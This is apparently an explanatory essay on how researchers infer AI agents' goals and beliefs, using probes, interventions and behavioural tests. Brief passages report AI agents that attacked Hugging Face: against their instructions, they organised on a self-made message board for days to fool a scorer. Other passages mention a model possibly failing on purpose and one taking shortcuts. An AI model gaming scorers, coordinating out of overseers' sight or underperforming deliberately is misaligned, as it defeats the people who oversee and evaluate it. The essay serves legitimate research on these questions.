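Aditya and Gerson suggest measuring how well we understand a behaviour by predicting it in untested conditions. They had little confidence that they could do this even for some of their own simple cases. Anthropic uses a similar standard for explanations that AI models write about other models' behaviour. Its researchers judge the explanations by whether a particular edit to the prompt changes the behaviour, without assuming that the explanations are true. This is close to applying the description criterion one motive at a time.

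### Rewriting Bun

When a person sets an agent's goal, we have less to infer about its motive, but it can still be hard to tell how much of its persistence comes from the agent itself. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a set of JavaScript tools, into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner estimated that the translation would take a small team a full year, according to a passage quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but it took 11 days with Claude.

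Sumner chose the goal because Bun's existing code kept producing crashes and memory bugs, and he supervised the work. A pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did much of the rewriting. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes the process as very sophisticated engineering, with trial runs, workflows that changed during the work, and reviews designed to find faults. The result seems to have been good enough for everyday use, since by 19 July Willison had found the names of 563 files in the new language inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

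We can predict a lot of what Claude wrote by supposing that it was trying to reproduce Bun in the new language. But a workflow can repeat that goal to the model at every step, so the 11 days of steady work are evidence about the model, the workflow and Sumner together. To find out how much the model contributed, someone could give it the same goal without the workflow and see how long it kept working toward it. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and engineers are less likely to write long posts about rewrites that failed.

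The Hugging Face agents are better evidence of persistence in that nobody gave them a workflow for fooling the scorer. They set up their own message board, divided the work and kept at it for days, although they had instructions to do something else.

### The comparison with ape language

In the 1970s, several teams tried to teach apes human language. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned some sign language, reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She may have invented a name for swans, or she may have named the water and then the bird, and we can't tell which from the anecdote. Herbert Terrace's team studied videos of another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and found that much of his signing imitated his teachers or responded to their prompts.

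Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn that research on scheming AI could repeat the mistakes of that period's ape researchers, whom they criticise for attributing human traits too readily, relying too much on anecdotes and lacking a strong theory. The danger may be greater with language models, which describe their actions in human terms. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board. In reply to a question about such language in the online comments, one of the investigators said excitement seemed common, but that they had been more likely to look at moments when agents made large advances. The quotations are therefore not a random sample of what the agents wrote.

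One reply is that researchers can run experiments on models that would have been impossible with Washoe, such as repeating the same situation hundreds of times and changing a single sentence. Aditya and Gerson used this method to reject a human-like motive for R1, which is what Summerfield and colleagues would want such research to be able to do. But the method has limits. *Model Incrimination* found no evidence that the model Kimi K2 Thinking believed it was going against users' wishes when it took shortcuts, but confounding factors kept the researchers from being confident that it had no such belief.

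Researchers can also be too reluctant to attribute motives. The researcher who raised the objection about o3 complained that people very often dismiss evidence of misbehaviour by saying that the model is just confused. That is a claim about the model's beliefs, and it needs testing as much as the claim that the model is scheming. If R1 had continued to fail on purpose after the user's wishes became clear, that would have been evidence against confusion.

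The warning about anecdotes applies most directly to the Hugging Face investigation. It is well documented that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, but the account of their motives still depends on reading transcripts. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI now examines its agents' chains of thought much more closely. This should help future investigators find suspicious reasoning sooner, but they will also need access to the model to test their interpretations of that reasoning.

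## Evidence from inside the network

An agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and its behaviour often fits several combinations of beliefs and goals. Someone with access to the model can look for those beliefs and goals inside the network. As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an *activation*. In GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, the list has 2,880 numbers. Researchers can record and change each number, but the numbers aren't labelled with what they represent.

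### How a probe works

A probe is a separate, much simpler program that predicts a fact from an activation alone. Suppose we want to know whether our van buyer's negotiator keeps track of the state of the clutch.

1. Collect several thousand negotiations, and have the owner admit in half of them that the clutch is worn.
2. Run the model on each one and save the activation $x$ at the last token.
3. Find weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make $w \cdot x + b$ positive when the clutch is worn and negative when it isn't.
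4. Test the formula on new negotiations.

This is a *linear* probe. A non-linear probe replaces the formula with a small neural network. It can find information stored in a more complicated form, but it may also do some of the computation itself.

If the probe does well on new negotiations, the activation contains information about the clutch, or about something that usually goes with it. A probe can also score well by memorising individual words. Researchers check for this by training a second probe on random labels (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026). If the second probe does just as well, the first probe's accuracy is little evidence of what the activation contains.

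A more serious problem is that the model may never use the information the probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future numbers, though the task requires no planning. To find out whether a model uses some information, we have to *intervene* by changing the activation and watching the output. We can delete the direction $w$ that the probe reads, add more of it (*steering*), or paste in an activation from another run (*patching*). If the negotiator's offers stay the same after we delete what the probe reads about the clutch, they did not depend on it.

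*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows that a probe can rely on largely different features from those a model uses to answer. Researchers studied a probe that uses the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to predict whether statements are true. They split the activations into thousands of simpler features. The features most important to the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those most important to the model's answers. Deleting features important to both changed up to 27% of the answers. Deleting features important only to the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%.

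Probes can also miss information that a model uses. In a study of vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), patching the objects' middle-layer activations changed the model's count, although probes could hardly read the count from them. In the last layer, probes read the count well from the objects' activations, but patching those activations had no effect.

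### The Othello network

The best-known early example, now mainly of historical interest, is a small network that learned Othello from lists of moves, without being shown a board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that a non-linear probe could read from the network's activations which squares held black or white discs. The researchers then altered the activations so that the probe would read a different board. In many cases the network's moves changed to suit the altered board, which is much better evidence of a world model than the probe's accuracy.

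Linear probes did badly in that study, and *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why. The network represents a disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and no single linear formula for "black" can cover both. When the researchers probed for "mine" and "yours" instead, linear probes worked, and simple additions to the activations controlled the network's moves. A failed probe may show only that the researchers were looking for the wrong concept.

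We can learn little about goals from OthelloGPT's network. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the model was trained on random legal moves, so its training did not favor winning.

### A language model in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a 2026 conference paper by Raghu Arghal and colleagues, applies probes to a system that does have a goal. GPT-OSS-20B received a maze drawn in text and had to reach a marked square in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. The mazes came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and six wall densities. The researchers made ten mazes for each combination and ran the model ten times on each maze.

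The model chose the best possible move less often as the grids became larger and the walls denser, falling from 100% of moves on open grids to 67% in the densest mazes. The researchers then rotated, reflected or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes alter the text but not the difficulty, and none made a statistically significant difference. Ward's adaptation criterion requires this kind of robustness, though the test covered only a very narrow range of environments.

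Another set of grids contained keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed but the key still there, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions may also have contributed, since they stressed that the model had to pick up the key before opening a door.

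In a third version, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. This is weaker evidence of distraction, because taking that route added no steps. But the model reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key (71% versus 76%).

### Maps and plans in the activations

For the second half of the study, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether each square of the grid was a wall, an open space, the goal or the model's own location. The probe received the square's coordinates and an activation from just before the model began to reason. A non-linear probe was right about 70% of the time, while a linear one reached at most 39%.

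The resulting map was blurred. The probe nearly always marked the true goal square as the goal, but it also marked several neighbouring squares. Its best single guess was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids. It was worse at finding walls. It isn't surprising that the activations contained some of the grid, since the whole grid was in the prompt. Whether the errors in the map help to explain the model's mistakes is a more interesting question.

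The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves together. From activations recorded before the reasoning, it got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get five moves right 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak baseline because routes often continue in the same direction. After the model had reasoned, decoding accuracy rose to 66.5% for the first move but fell from 75% to 60% for the map. The model may keep a rough picture of the maze while it reasons, and afterwards keep mostly what it needs for its next step.

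### A false belief or a missing goal

Suppose the goal is three squares to the model's right, and the model moves up. If the map in its activations puts the goal above and to the right, moving up is a sensible way to get there. Someone who looked only at the true grid would see a mistake, and might think the model wasn't really trying to reach the goal. Levine's pizza drone raised the same problem, but here we can see part of the model's map.

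Arghal and colleagues therefore calculated the best moves twice, once on the true grid and once on the decoded map. The last column of the table gives the share of mistaken moves that would have been correct if the decoded map had been accurate.

| Grid size | Best on the true grid | Best on the decoded map | Mistakes that fit the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
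| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 58% of the mistakes fit the map. The poster for *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* attributes many of the model's errors to inaccurate representations, not to a lack of goal-directedness.

However, the true grid predicted the model's moves at least as well as the map did at every size. On the smallest grids, about 9% of all moves were best on the true grid but not on the map, and about 1% were best on the map but not on the true grid. Errors by the probe probably caused most of these disagreements. On the largest grids, each figure was about 13%, so the map predicted the moves as well as the true grid did.

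Some mistakes would fit a wrong map by chance, since on an open grid up to two of the four moves bring the model closer to any given square. An experimenter could estimate how much of the 58% is due to chance by repeating the calculation with maps decoded from other, similar grids. In the densest mazes, only 37% of mistakes fit the map, which leaves more room for other explanations, such as bad planning. The map explained more moves when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal. This may reflect real uncertainty in the model, but allowing more positions also makes almost any move easier to justify.

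The interventions gave weaker evidence. The researchers pasted in activations from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. Changing one layer never altered the chosen move in 456 attempts. Changing every layer at once did alter it when they made the change at the tokens describing the grid or just before the answer. But replacing the grid's activations in every layer is close to showing the model a different grid, so it doesn't establish that the model used the map that the probe had read.

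The probe found which square was marked as the goal, but this doesn't show that the model wanted to reach it, because a model told to avoid that square would need the same information. We infer from the model's moves and the map together that it was trying to reach the square, much as we inferred from the forecast and the umbrella that Ben dislikes rain. The instructions supplied the goal, so the study can't show whether the model has goals of its own.

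The fully visible grid leaves out the cases where beliefs matter most. In a maze that the model uncovers as it moves, it has to remember where it has been, and its beliefs can go wrong in ways that the prompt doesn't correct. Arghal and colleagues tried such mazes, but GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and kept retracing its steps. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends, so the researchers left these mazes for later work. We don't know whether larger models have more precise maps, or whether similar maps guide agents that write software.

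### When an internal state counts as a belief

A map that a probe can read is not necessarily a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, each a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy:** the representation should mostly be true on subjects where we expect the model to know the answers.
- **Coherence:** if the model represents "Paris is in France" as true, it should represent the denial as false, and rewording the sentence should make no difference.
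- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the representation should work for different subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the representation, as people rely on beliefs, when it decides what to write.

To test whether a model uses a representation as a belief, we could ask it whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. Then we shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation in this way.

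A probe's accuracy alone is a poor test of whether it tracks truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that other researchers had trained to read whether a model takes a sentence to be true. The probes were right over 80% of the time on common facts. When the test included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other sentences with "not", so the probes weren't tracking truth. Coherence alone is also too weak a test, because a probe could instead track "most Westerners believe this", which follows nearly the same logic as "this is true".

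Later results are better but mixed. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes evidence that models have one direction for truth that carries over to new topics and another that depends on whether the sentence contains a negation.

By these standards, the map in the grid study is a weak candidate for a belief. It is roughly accurate, and the same probe can decode it at every grid size. But it shows the goal in several places at once, which is either incoherent or a sign of uncertainty, and there is little evidence that the model uses it.

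Herrmann and Levinstein chose their standards partly for usefulness. The better a representation meets them, the more it helps to think of it as a belief, so they apply something like Ward's description criterion to the inside of a network. They accept that many theories of belief don't require internal representations. They look inside because they think language models act too little for us to infer their beliefs from behaviour. That reason has weakened since 2024, because agents now carry out long tasks, which gives us much more behaviour to study.

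### Reading goals as well as beliefs

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes a more ambitious goal called *thought logging*, which would continuously record an AI system's most relevant propositional attitudes. A *propositional attitude* is a state such as believing that something is true, or wanting or intending it to be true.

Finding which concepts are active in a network isn't enough to identify the system's beliefs and goals. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. Even if we know the full proposition, for example that a group of people often fails to get loans, we can't tell from that alone whether the system believes this happens or has it as a goal.

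Existing methods give limited evidence of a model's beliefs and goals. Researchers have edited a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and it then advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome, it didn't mention the Eiffel Tower. Probes need examples with known answers, such as whether there is a disc on a square. We have no list of a model's true goals, so Chalmers thinks it is unclear how to extend probing from beliefs to goals.

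Newer tools produce open-ended descriptions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced language models that answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator could ask one of these activation oracles what the other model is trying to do. But the oracles are trained on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction said, so they may be less reliable about a goal that nobody wrote down.

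A *natural language autoencoder* has two parts. One turns an activation into a short English text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that the first part first learns from summaries of the preceding conversation. A good summary might be enough to rebuild much of an activation without revealing what the model wants.

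Chalmers avoids the dispute over whether AI systems have minds by allowing "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. This makes thought logging easier to defend, but it also means that a successful log would not show whether the system is an agent in any interesting sense.

### Preferences and plans in larger models

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) comes closest so far to reading a desire. Because the models' goals weren't known, the researchers used their choices instead. Two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, chose which task to complete from pairs drawn from a pool of 6,000. The researchers used these choices to fit a utility to each task, then trained a linear probe to predict it from the model's activations. On topics missing from the probe's training data, its predictions correlated with the utilities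 at 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen.

The probe's score seems to reflect how the model's current character values a task, not just which kinds of task the models like. The researchers tested this by changing the model's character while keeping the tasks the same. When Gemma played its usual assistant, harmful tasks scored 4.5 points lower than harmless ones. When it played an evil character, they scored 1.2 points higher. A comparison probe that used a separate program's reading of the same text didn't show this reversal.

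Steering changed which task Gemma chose. The researchers added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. As they varied the strength and sign of this change, the chance that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction had no effect. This is good evidence that Gemma uses the representation when it chooses.

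For the larger Qwen model, the same methods produced no comparable effect, so the evidence there comes mostly from decoding. The assistant's probe also did not transfer to a version of Qwen trained to be sadistic. Gilg and colleagues suggest that small models may compress different characters' preferences into a shared space, while larger ones keep them separate. They found no clear sign of a single set of preferences behind all the characters, which is some reason not to look for one agent in the weights.

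Preferring one task to another also falls short of having a goal. Zhou and Ackerman found that models didn't work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. One could steer Gemma towards a task it is already doing and have judges compare its work with and without steering. If steering improved the work, the representation would look more like a desire.

Other researchers have looked for plans, which are closer to intentions. Hanna and Ameisen say a model plans a future word if an internal representation causes it both to write that word and to prepare for it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that plans to write "accountant" should first write "an". Qwen-3 14B usually did, while the smallest models in the family always wrote "a". Deleting features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in models that had failed to write "an" made it more likely.

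This is planning about two words ahead. When the models wrote rhyming couplets, they often chose a rhyme early but seldom shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it. An earlier study had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, did shape the line this way. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examined where in the network such plans form and concluded that the location depends on the model's size and architecture, so results from one model may not hold for another.

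In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic found internal representations of emotion concepts in a more recent commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They report that these representations shape the model's behaviour. Such representations could influence which goals a model pursues, but they aren't goals themselves.

### Why internal readings need behavioural tests

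Friedman and Duede argue that researchers who search networks for beliefs and desires are often working at the wrong level. In an analogy they borrow from neuroscience, nobody would discover flight by examining an ostrich feather. We have to see birds fly before we can ask what feathers contribute.

Their main example is the difference between believing something and *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A builder may budget for the highest possible price of timber without believing that timber will cost that much. Acceptance guides action and can be fairly coherent, so a state could do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's standards without being a belief. The difference appears when circumstances change, because acceptance depends on what is at stake, whereas belief should depend on the evidence. A probe trained in one setting therefore can't distinguish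 the two.

Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. While writing a couplet, a model that has settled on "hat" as its rhyme word may also keep "cat" active and write a line that suits both. Another philosopher took this as a sign that the model isn't committed to its plan. Friedman and Duede reply that people also choose plans that leave a good alternative open. To decide between these readings, we would have to see what the model does when its first choice becomes impossible.

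This seems right as an objection to probes used alone, but it is less convincing as a reason to put internal evidence second, because behavioural evidence has the opposite weakness. Rajcic and Søgaard's cases show that several goals can fit everything a system has done. An internal reading might distinguish some of those goals before anyone sees a situation where they lead to different behaviour. Friedman and Duede accept that such readings can be valuable and want researchers to combine them with tests that vary the instructions, the tools and the earlier conversation.

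Gilg and colleagues' change of character is a simple version of such a test, and we could run a similar one on the negotiator. In one set of negotiations, we would vary the evidence about the clutch by adding a mechanic's report. In another, we would keep the evidence fixed and raise the cost of buying a van with a bad clutch. If the probe's reading changed with the report but not with the cost, and altering the activation changed the negotiator's offers in both sets, "belief" would be a reasonable word for what the probe had detected.
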